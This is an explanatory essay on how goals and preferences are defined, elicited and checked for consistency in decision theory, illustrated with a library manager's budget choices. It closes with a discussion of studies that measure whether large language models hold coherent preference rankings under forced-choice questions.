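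Wellman and Doyle built their definition of a goal on this idea. The agent first describes outcomes by a list of attributes, so that no two outcomes share a description. They call such a description a framing, and it is exact if every combination of attribute values describes a possible outcome. One attribute records whether some condition γ holds. The agent then compares pairs of outcomes that have the same values, x, for all the other attributes, but differ in whether γ holds. The condition is a goal if

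$$(\gamma, x) \succeq (\neg\gamma, x)$$

for every x for which both outcomes exist. It is a strict goal if at least one of these comparisons is strict. The other attributes can therefore make a goal irrelevant, as a dry winter might make the roof irrelevant, but they can never make it harmful.

The definition covers only what an agent finds desirable. Planning researchers also use "goal" to mean something an agent has committed to pursuing, but Wellman and Doyle set that sense aside.

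Achieving a goal can still leave the agent worse off, because the preference for it assumes that all else is equal, including the money left in the budget. A roof repair that costs 6 always leaves the manager with less money than no repair. When she calls the repair a goal, she means that she would take it if it were free.

Checking the definition literally would take her as much work as omniscient evaluation. With her other three goals and ten uncertain factors all free to vary, she would have to compare 472,392 pairs to be sure that the roof was a goal, exactly the number of pay-offs she was trying to avoid. In practice she would look for a reversal, a situation in which she would rather have the leaking roof even if the repair were free. A single reversal would refute the claim that the roof is a goal. If she can't think of one after a reasonable search, she has good grounds for the claim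 but no proof, because she may have missed a case, such as a colony of protected bats living in the rafters.

### The raincoat

Whether something counts as a goal can also depend on which attributes the agent chooses. Wellman and Doyle's example uses three statements, "I am wearing a raincoat", "I am out in the rain" and "my dog has no fleas". The speaker prefers to have a dog without fleas and not to be out in the rain. The speaker also prefers to wear the raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear it indoors.

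If these three statements are the attributes, all eight combinations are possible. Staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Neither wearing the coat nor going without it is a goal, because wearing it is preferred in the rain and going without it is preferred indoors.

Suppose the speaker keeps the attributes for the coat and the dog but replaces the one for the rain with two others, "coat on indoors" and "coat off indoors".

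| Situation | Coat on indoors | Coat off indoors |
|---|---|---|
| In the rain, coat on | no | no |
| In the rain, coat off | no | no |
| Indoors, coat on | yes | no |
| Indoors, coat off | no | yes |

These attributes still distinguish every outcome. In the rain, the speaker can take the coat off without changing either new attribute. Indoors, taking it off changes both, so no two indoor outcomes differ only in the coat. The remaining pairs, all in the rain, favour the coat, so wearing it becomes a goal. If the extra attributes were "coat on in the rain" and "coat off in the rain", going without a coat would become a goal instead.

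Suppose that under some description neither a condition nor its opposite is a strict goal, but the condition affects the agent's preferences. Wellman and Doyle proved that one description then makes the condition a strict goal and another makes its opposite one, and that neither description contains a redundant attribute. They also proved that a goal under an exact description remains a goal however the agent describes everything else. The manager should therefore choose attributes that can vary independently, and distrust any goal that appears only when some combinations of attributes are impossible.

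They suggested several repairs for cases like the raincoat. The speaker can write the qualification into the goal, as in "either I am not in the rain or I am wearing a raincoat", and adjust the other attributes to match. The speaker can also look for a more basic goal that explains the preference, such as being dry, or make the goal conditional by considering only outcomes in the rain, where wearing the coat is a goal without qualification.

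Stating the more basic goal is the most informative repair, since that goal also covers umbrellas and bus shelters, but finding it takes some insight. Making the goal conditional is easier and fits how agents learn. Doyle and colleagues pointed out that new knowledge rules out some outcomes, and this can change which conditions count as desires. A speaker who learns that they will have to stand in the rain comes to want a coat without changing any underlying preference.

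### What a list of goals settles

A list of goals ranks outcomes. According to Wellman and Doyle, one outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every goal the other meets and the two don't differ in anything the goals leave out. This relation is transitive but leaves many pairs unranked.

Suppose that all four of the manager's goals meet the definition, that having each one is always strictly better than not having it, and that she doesn't care about unspent money because it goes back to the council. She can afford eight sets of goals, which form 28 pairs. Doing nothing is worse than each of the other seven sets. The roof alone, the evenings alone and the archive alone are each worse than the two larger affordable sets that include them. These comparisons rank 13 pairs and leave 15 unranked. No set yet ranks above the branch alone, the roof with the evenings, the roof with the archive,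 or the evenings with the archive.

The proportion of ranked pairs falls quickly as the list of goals grows. Ten goals that can hold in any combination give 1,024 combinations and 523,776 pairs. One combination contains the other in only 58,025 of these pairs, about 11 per cent.

Further deduction won't close the gaps, because the manager hasn't said enough. Wellman and Doyle proved that, under an exact description, the list of goals determines how a pair is ranked only when every complete preference order that fits the goals ranks that pair the same way. If the roof is worth 6 to her and the evenings 5, the roof alone is better, but swapping those values makes the evenings alone better, and both are goals in either case. To settle the question, she has to add how strongly she wants each goal and, for combinations, how the goals affect one another's value.

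### Ranking one goal above another

Doyle and colleagues extended the definition so that an agent can compare two goals directly, without numbers. In their logic, condition p is "desired over" condition q if every outcome with p but not q is at least as good as every outcome with q but not p, provided the two outcomes match on everything irrelevant to whether p or q is true. "The roof over the evenings" then means that a sound roof without evening opening is at least as good as evening opening with a leaking roof, when the archive, the branch and everything else are the same. The comparison excludes outcomes with both goals or neither.

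This gives the manager's original judgements a precise meaning. We assume they are all strict. She ranks the roof above the archive, so with the evenings held fixed, the roof with the evenings beats the archive with the evenings. The roof with the evenings also beats the evenings alone, which she ranks above the branch, so it beats the branch too. Of the four previously unbeaten sets, only the roof with the evenings and the roof with the archive remain. The choice between them depends only on how she ranks the evenings against the archive, which she has never compared.

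Her ranking of the roof above the branch followed by transitivity, but under this definition that step needs a proof. Suppose the library opens in the evenings. The roof and evening hours together are at least as good as the roof and the branch, because she ranks evening hours above the branch. The roof and the branch are at least as good as evening hours and the branch, because she ranks the roof above evening hours. So, given evening hours, the roof is at least as good as the branch. A similar argument works if the library stays closed in the evenings.

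But transitivity can fail for compound conditions. No outcome satisfies "branch" without also satisfying "roof or branch", so each condition trivially counts as desired over the other. The same is true of "roof or branch" and "roof". Chaining these empty comparisons would rank the branch above the roof, which the manager denies. Doyle and colleagues proved transitivity only under restrictions, and simple, separate conditions such as her four goals satisfy them.

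### Splitting a goal into parts

Planning programs often divide a compound goal into subgoals and pursue them separately, but Doyle, Shoham and Wellman showed that the parts may not be goals at all. Suppose digitising the archive consists of scanning the documents and cataloguing the scans. The manager thinks it best to do both. She would rather do neither than scan without cataloguing, because nobody could find anything, and she thinks cataloguing nonexistent scans would be worse still.

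Scanning and cataloguing together is a goal because it is better than each alternative. Neither is a goal by itself. Without a catalogue, for example, she would rather not scan. A program that treats each part as worth having may stop after the scanning and leave her worse off than if it had never started. Doyle and colleagues concluded that a planner that splits goals this way either risks acting against its preferences or has added unstated assumptions that change them. Combining goals is safer, because if two simple, separate conditions are both desires, then having both is also a desire.

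A planner could still split the archive goal into scanning and cataloguing if it were certain to finish both. Each task is then a desire given that the other will be completed. It is a mistake to treat either task as a desire without that condition.

### Conditional preferences and CP-nets

Many of the manager's preferences are probably conditional. In a variant of the library case, suppose that she always prefers a repaired roof. She prefers to open in the evenings if the roof is repaired, but to stay closed if it isn't, because she doesn't want readers sitting under a leaking roof.

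Boutilier and colleagues developed a notation for preferences like these, the conditional preference network, or CP-net. For each feature of an outcome, the user names its parents, which are the other features that affect which value she prefers. She then fills in a table that ranks the feature's values for each combination of the parents' values, with all else equal. In the library example, the roof has no parents and is the parent of evening opening.

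| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | none | repaired over unrepaired |
| Evenings | roof repaired | open over closed |
| Evenings | roof unrepaired | closed over open |

Twenty yes-or-no features produce 1,048,576 outcomes, but if each feature has at most two parents, the tables need no more than 80 rows.

Write R for a repaired roof, H for evening opening, and a bar over a letter for its opposite. The row for the roof applies whether or not the library opens in the evenings, so it gives two comparisons, $RH \succ \bar R H$ and $R\bar H \succ \bar R\bar H$. The rows for the evenings give $RH \succ R\bar H$ and $\bar R\bar H \succ \bar R H$. Together they rank all four outcomes:

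$$RH \succ R\bar H \succ \bar R\bar H \succ \bar R H$$

The manager never compared a repaired roof without evening opening to an unrepaired roof with it, but her other preferences imply that she ranks the repaired roof higher. Had she preferred evening opening whatever the state of the roof, this pair would be unranked. Boutilier and colleagues get a complete order in the same way from a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish and red with the vegetables. They found it somewhat surprising that so few statements are enough. They also pointed out that, in their notation, violating the preference about a parent variable is worse than violating the preference about a child variable, which depends on the parent. In the library, a repaired roof with closed evenings violates only the preference about evenings, so it ranks above an unrepaired roof with closed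 evenings, which violates only the preference about the roof.

This priority doesn't settle every comparison. The manager might also consider an evening café (C) and want it if the library opens in the evenings but not otherwise. Then $R\bar H C$ (a repaired roof and a café, but no evening opening) violates two lower preferences, while $\bar R\bar H\bar C$ (an unrepaired roof, no evening opening and no café) violates only the highest one. The tables don't rank this pair, though they rank the other 27 pairs among the eight outcomes.

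To find the best outcome, the user starts with the features that have no parents and works down, giving each feature its best value given the choices already made. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of features. The method also works when a feature's value is already fixed. If the council forbids work on the roof, the manager chooses closed evenings and no café. Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that uses this method to lay out medical records. A physician states how each of six items should appear, depending on the others. When a viewer zooms in on part of a scan, the program fixes that choice and works through the tables again.

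A budget is more awkward because it rules out combinations instead of fixing a single feature. The manager may then need to compare particular outcomes, which can be far harder than finding the best one.

### How hard it is to compare two outcomes

An outcome dominates another if every ranking that fits the tables puts it higher. To prove this, one looks for a sequence of improving changes. Each step changes one feature to a value that the user prefers, given the current values of its parents, and leaves everything else alone. Starting from evening opening under a leaking roof, the manager can close in the evenings, repair the roof and then open again:

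$$\bar R H \to \bar R\bar H \to R\bar H \to RH$$

Each step is an improvement, so the last outcome dominates the first. Boutilier and colleagues proved that such a sequence always establishes dominance. They also proved that, if no feature depends on itself through a chain of parents, one outcome dominates another only if such a sequence exists.

The search is difficult because a reasonable first step can lead to a dead end. In one of their examples, someone prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. They want a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. A black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt is better than a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, because changing the second outfit's jacket and then its shirt produces the first, and each change is an improvement. Changing the trousers to black is also an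 improvement, but the search then can't reach the first outfit, because changing them back to white would make the outfit worse.

The difficulty depends on the shape of the network. If each feature has two values and the network is a tree, meaning that no feature has more than one parent, a simple method needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of features. No method that writes out the whole sequence can do much better, because features may have to change back and forth. Boutilier and colleagues constructed a chain of 21 features in which the shortest sequence has 121 steps.

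The time remains polynomial when features can have several parents, as long as the links form no loops even if one ignores their direction. Allowing such loops makes the problem NP-complete, even if at most one directed path connects any two features. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds a solution quickly. Boutilier and colleagues left open how hard the problem is for networks in which many paths can connect the same two features.

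Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that comparing two outcomes is PSPACE-complete when the network may contain cycles of dependence. This puts the comparison among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof uses planning problems, treating an improving change as an action that a planner can take only under certain conditions, and a sequence of improvements as a plan. In the worst case, comparing two outcomes is therefore as hard as the planning that the preferences were meant to guide.

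These are worst-case results, and the library's three features pose no difficulty. A manager with dozens of interdependent goals could use an easier test, which Boutilier and colleagues call an ordering query. It checks whether her tables allow one outcome to be placed above another, rather than whether they require it. If the network has no cycles, she can get an answer for at least one direction of any pair in time proportional to the number of features, and she can put any set of outcomes in an order that doesn't contradict her tables. That is good enough for a shop deciding which products to show first, but someone may read the list as a ranking she has endorsed, when her tables leave many neighbouring items unranked.

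### When the conditions contradict each other

Tables without cycles of dependence always fit at least one ranking. Tables with cycles can too. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine. The preferred wine depends on the main course and the preferred main course depends on the wine, but the preferences are consistent, and no network without a cycle could express them.

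They also give an example of inconsistent preferences, which can be restated for the library. Suppose the manager prefers to open the library in the evenings if the café is open and to keep it closed if the café is closed. But she prefers the café closed when the library is open and open when the library is closed. Each preference makes sense by itself. Together they lead from both being open to only the library, then to neither, then to only the café, and back to both. Each step is an improvement, so every outcome is better than itself.

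Boutilier and colleagues showed that indifference can cause a contradiction even without a cycle of dependence. Suppose the manager will open the library one evening a week and says that, all else equal, Tuesday and Thursday are equally good. She also wants the café to open on the same day as the library. Then Tuesday for both is better than a Tuesday library with a Thursday café, which is as good as Thursday for both. Thursday for both is better than a Thursday library with a Tuesday café, which is as good as Tuesday for both, so Tuesday for both would have to be better than itself. She probably meant that the days should match and that she didn't mind which day it was. If she had left Tuesday and Thursday unranked instead of calling them equal, no contradiction would have followed.

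### Judging a goal by the best outcomes

Craig Boutilier's *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994) had earlier proposed a logic that gives goals a different meaning. Its basic statement is "ideally B, given A", which is true if B holds in the best of the outcomes where A holds. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman's logic compares matched pairs of outcomes across the whole range, while Boutilier's considers only the best outcomes where A holds.

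The two logics disagree about the variant library case. The best of the four outcomes has a repaired roof and evening opening, so in Boutilier's logic the library should ideally open in the evenings. In the logic of relative desire, evening opening is not a desire, because the preference reverses if the roof leaks. The two logics also treat the archive differently. In the best outcome the manager both scans and catalogues, so in Boutilier's logic ideally she scans and ideally she catalogues, even though she would regret doing only one.

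Boutilier's reading requires less knowledge from a bounded agent, who has to know only what the best case looks like. It also handles exceptions well, since "ideally open" and "ideally closed, given a leaking roof" can both be true. But it doesn't help the agent choose between outcomes that fall short of the best unless the agent adds a conditional statement for each kind of shortfall. A manager who can't afford everything always chooses between such outcomes, so the comparison with all else equal suits her better.

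Boutilier's logic has an advantage in dealing with uncertainty. It ranks outcomes by how normal they are as well as by preference, and the agent looks for the best outcomes among those it would normally expect. The agent needs no probabilities, but it may ignore a rare disaster that a careful manager would insure against. Doyle and colleagues left beliefs out of their logic because they thought some situations call for reasoning about desires separately. They suggested that probabilities could strengthen the logic's rules where an agent has them.

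### Checking a stated preference

The manager can test a statement such as "evening opening is better than a branch" before she relies on it.

1. She should write down a pair of outcomes that the statement compares, one with evening opening and no branch, the other with a branch and no evening opening, and everything else the same. If no such pair exists, the statement is empty.
2. She should then change the background and look for a reversal. If the university opens its reading room to the public every night, she may prefer the branch, and in that case her statement needs the condition that the reading room stays closed.
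3. If her attributes can't vary independently, she should describe the outcomes again and repeat the test, in case the preference depends on the description, as it did with the raincoat.
4. Where a condition refers to another preference, she should follow the chain of conditions. If it leads back to evening opening, she should look for a circle of improvements, and she should also check any claim that two things are equally good.

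## Obtaining the comparisons and checking their consistency

These checks only help with goals the manager has already listed. If she has forgotten a goal, she will never compare it with anything, so no check of her comparisons will reveal the omission.

### Listing the goals

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three experiments with business students that measured how many of their own objectives people leave out. The students wrote down every objective that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme or a summer internship. They then received a master list of about thirty possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and matched these to what they had written. A ticked objective without a match was one that the student cared about but had failed to name.

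| Average per student | MBA programme | MBA programme (executive students) | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Named without help | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only from the list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The objectives that students missed were often important to them. In the first experiment, 71 per cent of students had left out at least one of their own top five, and 10 per cent had left out the most important one. Among the executive students, who ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, the figures were 79 and 35 per cent. The internship students were in the middle of making the decision and had a week to think about it. They rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4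 for those they had named.

People may tick anything on a printed list that sounds worthwhile. Bond and colleagues partly checked for this by adding an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, which scored only 2.9. But they added it at the rating stage, so the check doesn't show how many students would have ticked it. They also counted objectives that are only means to others, so a student who wrote "a higher salary" and later ticked "learn new skills" may not have overlooked much. On the other hand, students were generous in matching. One matched "an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts, which made the original list look more complete than it was. "About half" is therefore a rough figure, but a manager who lists four objectives still has reason to suspect that the list is incomplete.

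A follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster. Of 78 usable answers, 49 per cent said they had thought about too few aspects of the choice and 36 per cent said they had not thought hard enough. Two remedies worked best in the experiments that followed. One gave people category names to fill in. The other warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to find more. Both produced longer lists without lowering their quality, while showing people sample objectives helped less. The manager could write "readers", "staff", "building" and "collection" at the top of four columns and assume that her first attempt is incomplete.

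### Ways of asking

Comparing every pair of n goals takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four goals and 190 for twenty.

Sorting takes fewer questions than asking about all 190 pairs. Twenty goals can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and a yes-or-no answer can't be sure of eliminating more than half of the orders that remain. Because this number lies between 2⁶¹ and 2⁶², any sorting method needs at least 62 answers in the worst case. But sorting works only if the order is complete and transitive. If the manager replies that she can't say which of two goals is better, the method can't place them. If her preferences form a cycle, a sort that uses 62 answers will probably miss it, because it infers her preferences on the other 128 pairs. Asking about every pair takes about three times as long, but the extra answers check those inferences.

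She could also say how many times as good one goal is as another. Nineteen such ratios would be enough to score twenty goals, and they would show how strongly she prefers each one. They are harder to give than yes-or-no answers, and again their consistency can be checked only if she gives more than nineteen.

Observing the manager's choices requires no questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without mentioning mental states, though most economists did not follow him. But choices depend on prices and beliefs as well as preferences. If the manager repairs the roof instead of opening a branch, she may prefer the roof, or she may have chosen it only because she noticed that it leaves 4 in the budget while the branch leaves 3. With only four goals, she might as well judge all six pairs directly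 instead, as long as she may answer "I can't say".

### Picking the next question

When there are too many pairs to ask about, it makes sense to ask only the questions that could change the decision. Researchers on preference elicitation often use minimax regret for this. Let U be the set of utility functions that fit the answers so far. The regret of choosing plan x is what the agent would lose, compared with the best plan, if the least favourable function in U were the true one:

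$$MR(x) = \max_{y}\ \max_{u \in U}\ [u(y) - u(x)]$$

The agent provisionally chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes this as letting an adversary pick the agent's utility function from U.

Suppose that the values of the manager's goals add up and that the roof is worth 10. Her answers so far imply that evening opening is worth between 3 and 9 and the archive between 4 and 6. The only plans that could be best are the roof with evening opening and the roof with the archive. If she chooses evening opening, she can lose at most 6 − 3 = 3. If she chooses the archive, she can lose at most 9 − 4 = 5. Evening opening is therefore the provisional choice.

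*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) recommends choosing a question by looking at the provisional choice and the rival that the adversary would use against it, then asking about whichever value could reduce the regret most. Here that means the value of evening opening or of the archive. A program might ask whether evening opening is worth at least 6, that is, six tenths as much as the roof. If she says yes, the archive can't beat it and the questions can stop. If she says no, evening opening lies between 3 and 6, and the program switches to the archive, with a maximum regret of 6 − 4 = 2. Asking whether the archive is worth at least 5 would be less useful, because a yes would leave the maximum regret at 3.

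The program keeps asking questions until the regret is low enough for the agent to accept. *RIGA* (2023), which applies the method to large search problems, points out that setting this threshold to zero guarantees the best plan. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) develops a different approach but acknowledges that minimax regret guarantees bounds on the quality of the result. *UCP-Networks* (2013) argues for weighing the burden that questions place on the person answering against the improvement in the decision.

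The guarantee assumes that the agent has a true utility function and that this function belongs to U. The manager has never ranked evening opening against the archive, and a question about "six tenths of the roof" may lead her to invent a number that settles the ranking without her noticing. Regret also counts an unlikely utility function as much as a likely one, which is reasonable only if she has no idea which is likelier. In larger problems, calculating regret directly is often infeasible.

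### When the answers go round in a circle

Suppose that someone asks the manager about all six pairs and insists on an answer each time. She puts the roof (R) above evening opening (H) and the archive (D), puts H above D, and puts both above the branch (B). On the last question, however, thinking of a new estate without a library, she puts B above R. There are now two circles of three:

$$R \succ H \succ B \succ R \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \succ D \succ B \succ R$$

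When someone has answered every pair with a strict preference, there is a quick way to count these circles. If goal i wins $w_i$ of its comparisons, the number of circles of three is

$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

In this case R and H win two comparisons each and D and B win one each, so there are 4 − 2 = 2 circles. If the result is zero, there are no circles of any length.

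The best-known reason for avoiding circular preferences is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she prefers. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays again for B and then pays again for A. She has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a preferred swap, whatever she has already paid, but a sensible collector might stop after one round. A simpler objection is that circular preferences give the manager no guidance, because whichever of R, H and B she picks, she prefers another.

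A common repair is to reverse as few answers as possible. Reversing "B above R" removes both circles, while reversing "R above H" would leave the circle through the archive. Finding the smallest set of reversals is an NP-hard problem, which makes it difficult for long lists, but a computer can solve it exactly for twenty goals by working through the roughly one million subsets of those goals.

The smallest repair may not be the right one, because counting reversals ignores how carefully the manager made each judgment. She may have thought harder about the branch than about anything else. It is better to use the count to decide which question to ask her again. The encyclopedia describes someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 because of its red ball, box 2 beats box 3 because of its green ball, and box 3 beats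 box 1 because of its blue ball. Each answer has a good reason, but the reason changes from pair to pair. If the manager judged the roof by its effect on the books and the branch by the number of people it would reach, reversing an answer would hide the conflict between those two criteria.

Very small differences can also make the comparisons inconsistent. Suppose a drinker can't taste the difference between cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar, and so calls each cup as good as the next. Over 999 steps, these judgements imply that unsweetened coffee is as good as coffee with 999 grains, which the drinker denies. The inconsistency comes from treating "I can't tell them apart" as "they are exactly equal", rather than from any single answer.

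### Saaty's consistency ratio

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed a way to measure inconsistency when people give ratios. In his Analytic Hierarchy Process, which dates from the 1970s, the agent compares items in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally good) to 9 (extremely superior). The ratios form a matrix. If they are perfectly consistent, so that the ratio of R to B is always the ratio of R to H times the ratio of H to B, the largest eigenvalue λ of the matrix equals the number of items n. Otherwise λ is larger. Saaty divided the excess by n − 1, then compared it with RI, the average result for matrices filled at random:

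$$CR = \frac{(\lambda - n)/(n-1)}{RI}$$

His usual limit is 0.1, and RI is about 0.58 for three items.

Suppose the manager says the roof is twice as good as evening opening, evening opening is three times as good as the branch, and the roof is four times as good as the branch. Her first two answers imply a last ratio of 6, so her answers are out by a factor of k = 6/4 = 1.5. For three items, λ = 1 + k^(1/3) + k^(−1/3) = 3.018. The excess over 3, divided by 2, is 0.009, and dividing that by 0.58 gives a consistency ratio of about 0.016, well within the limit. The method gives the goals weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12.

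Now suppose she says the roof is only half as good as the branch. Then k = 12, λ is 3.726 and the ratio is about 0.63. The three answers form a circle, and the weights become 0.33 for the roof, 0.38 for evening opening and 0.29 for the branch. Evening opening gets the largest weight even though she said the roof was twice as good as evening opening, so she should review her answers before using these weights.

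A low consistency ratio does not rule out a circle. Saaty's scale allows values between 1 and 2 for items that are very close. If R is 1.2 times as good as H, H is 1.2 times as good as B, and B is 1.2 times as good as R, the ratio is only about 0.03. The ratio measures how far the answers as a whole are from consistency, and a circle of weak preferences is close to consistent. The limit of 0.1 is a convention. Saaty justified it by saying that inconsistency should matter an order of magnitude less than consistency, but this doesn't show that 0.08 is safe or 0.12 dangerous.

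Critics have also objected that "twice as good" may have no definite meaning without a natural zero for the value of a goal. Saaty replied that people do make such judgements, and cited tests in which they estimated areas and other physical quantities well. But those quantities have a natural zero, and the estimates can be checked against measurements. Another difficulty is that the scale stops at 9. If R is five times as good as H, and H is five times as good as B, then R should be 25 times as good as B, but the agent can't give that answer. Saaty proposed grouping items of similar size and comparing them within groups.

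The most damaging criticism, which Valerie Belton and Tony Gear demonstrated in 1983, is that adding an option can reverse the order of two others. In a library version of their example, the manager scores the archive and evening opening on two equally important criteria, giving them 3 and 1 for preservation and 1 and 4 for attracting visitors. The standard method rescales the scores on each criterion to add up to 1 and then averages them. Evening opening gets (1/4 + 4/5)/2 = 0.525 and the archive gets 0.475. If she adds a second evening plan with the same scores as the first, the archive moves into first place with (3/5 + 1/9)/2 = 0.356, and each evening plan gets 0.322.

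Defenders replied that this is sometimes reasonable, because a thing may be worth less when it is no longer rare. That is true of some goods, but it doesn't fit a library where the second evening plan is only another proposal. They also offered a version that divides each score by the best score on that criterion, so that adding a copy doesn't change the scores. Evening opening then stays ahead, by 1.33 to 1.25. But a new option that scores 8 for visitors would raise the best score and put the archive ahead of evening opening, by 1.13 to 0.83.

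### Outranking

Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, began developing a family of methods in the 1960s that compare items without turning the agent's judgements into a single score. Each criterion has a weight and a threshold below which differences don't count. To compare two items, the analyst adds up the weights of the criteria on which the first is at least as good as the second, or falls short by no more than the threshold. If the total reaches a set level, the first item outranks the second, meaning that it is judged at least as good overall, unless it is worse on some criterion by more than a veto limit.

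The following scores are invented. Differences of up to 10 points don't count, the required total is 0.7, and there is no veto.

| Goal | Visitors (weight 0.4) | Preservation (0.4) | Low running costs (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 75 | 90 | 60 |
| Evenings | 80 | 10 | 50 |
| Archive | 30 | 70 | 55 |
| Branch | 35 | 0 | 0 |

The roof outranks evening opening with a total of 1, because its 5-point deficit on visitors is too small to count. Evening opening reaches only 0.6 against the roof, so the preference is strict. Evening opening and the archive each reach 0.6 against the other, so neither outranks the other and the pair stays unranked. The remaining comparisons put the roof above the archive, and all three goals above the branch. This is the relation the manager started with.

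The method therefore allows gaps in the ranking, and its thresholds deal with the coffee drinker's problem. But whether it leaves the archive and evening opening unranked depends on the settings. If the required total were 0.6, each would outrank the other, and they would count as equally good. If deficits of more than 50 points were also vetoed, evening opening would no longer outrank the archive, because it is 60 points behind on preservation, and the archive would be preferred. Outranking can also produce circles, as with the Christmas ornaments, because different criteria may decide different pairs. The analyst should vary the settings and report only the preferences that hold under all of them.

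### Necessary and possible preferences

Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński introduced robust ordinal regression in 2008. The agent judges a few pairs, and the analyst considers every value function of a chosen form that agrees with those judgements, rather than settling on particular weights. One item is necessarily preferred to another if every such function gives it at least as high a value, and possibly preferred if at least one does.

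If we again assume that the values of separate goals add up and that each goal is worth having, the manager's original judgements settle 25 of the 28 pairs formed by her eight affordable plans. The list of goals alone settles 13. Three pairs remain undecided: evenings against archive, roof with evenings against roof with archive, and roof alone against evenings with archive. Ranking H against D would settle the first two.

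Necessary preferences are always transitive but may leave some pairs of goals unranked. Because different functions may support different comparisons, possible preferences can form cycles, although they cover every pair. Separating the two shows the manager which conclusions follow from her answers and which would follow only from an analyst's choice of weights. Both still depend on the assumed form of the function. If a repaired roof makes evening opening more valuable, simply adding the values is wrong, and some of the 25 conclusions may be wrong too.

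### What forced choice hides

All these methods need a way to record that the agent has no preference, but many experimenters don't allow that answer. If the manager has to choose between evening opening and the archive, she will name one. The record will look the same whether she prefers it strongly or slightly, thinks the two are equal, can't compare them, or would need to know more about next year's budget. Asking her repeatedly helps a little, because an even split shows that she has no firm preference, but it can't distinguish indifference from an unranked pair.

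In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer preference relations from 23 large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce written answers. They gave the models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and told them to reply only "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers selected the most informative ones as they went along. They showed each pair in both orders and fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies normally around a mean. The chance that one outcome is chosen over another is then Φ(d/s), where d is the gap between their means, s is the square root of their combined variances and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, then d and s are both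 1, and the first outcome should be chosen 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models were more decisive, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They also tested two models with translated questions, typing errors, different labels and long stretches of irrelevant code, and the rankings remained highly correlated.

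The evidence for transitivity is stronger than the evidence for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot decline to rank a pair. Some models picked the same letter regardless of the order in which the outcomes appeared. The researchers interpreted this as expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into an even split. But a model would produce the same split if it had no ranking of the two outcomes, or if it habitually picked "A".

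Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. In a separate test, they put survey questions to five models and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The models' answers often shifted by more than human answers typically differ between countries. These results need not contradict Mazeika and colleagues' checks, which changed the wording but kept the forced choice, because a ranking could stay the same when translated into Korean and still depend on the lack of a third option.

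*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) measured how often models use that option. It asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". These made up between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. The study also had the models choose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, and compared the ranking of values implied by those choices with the stated one. Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons raised the rank correlation for one large model from about 0.2 to about 0.7, apparently because it removed weak preferences from the stated ranking. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation close to zero or below it for many models, because too few decisive answers remained for a reliable ranking. Since the rankings excluded neutral answers, the rise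 to 0.7 shows that the model's firm stated preferences match its choices better, but not that it has a complete ranking.

Even among forced choices, the inconsistencies may not be random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports how seven models compared jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model's choices came from a single ranking with independent random noise, and it chose R over H 70 per cent of the time and H over B 80 per cent of the time, it would have to choose R over B at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than sampling error could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed fixed. Choosing R over B only 60 per cent of the time would break the rule without forming a circle,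 so the result is compatible with the low rate of circles that Mazeika and colleagues found.

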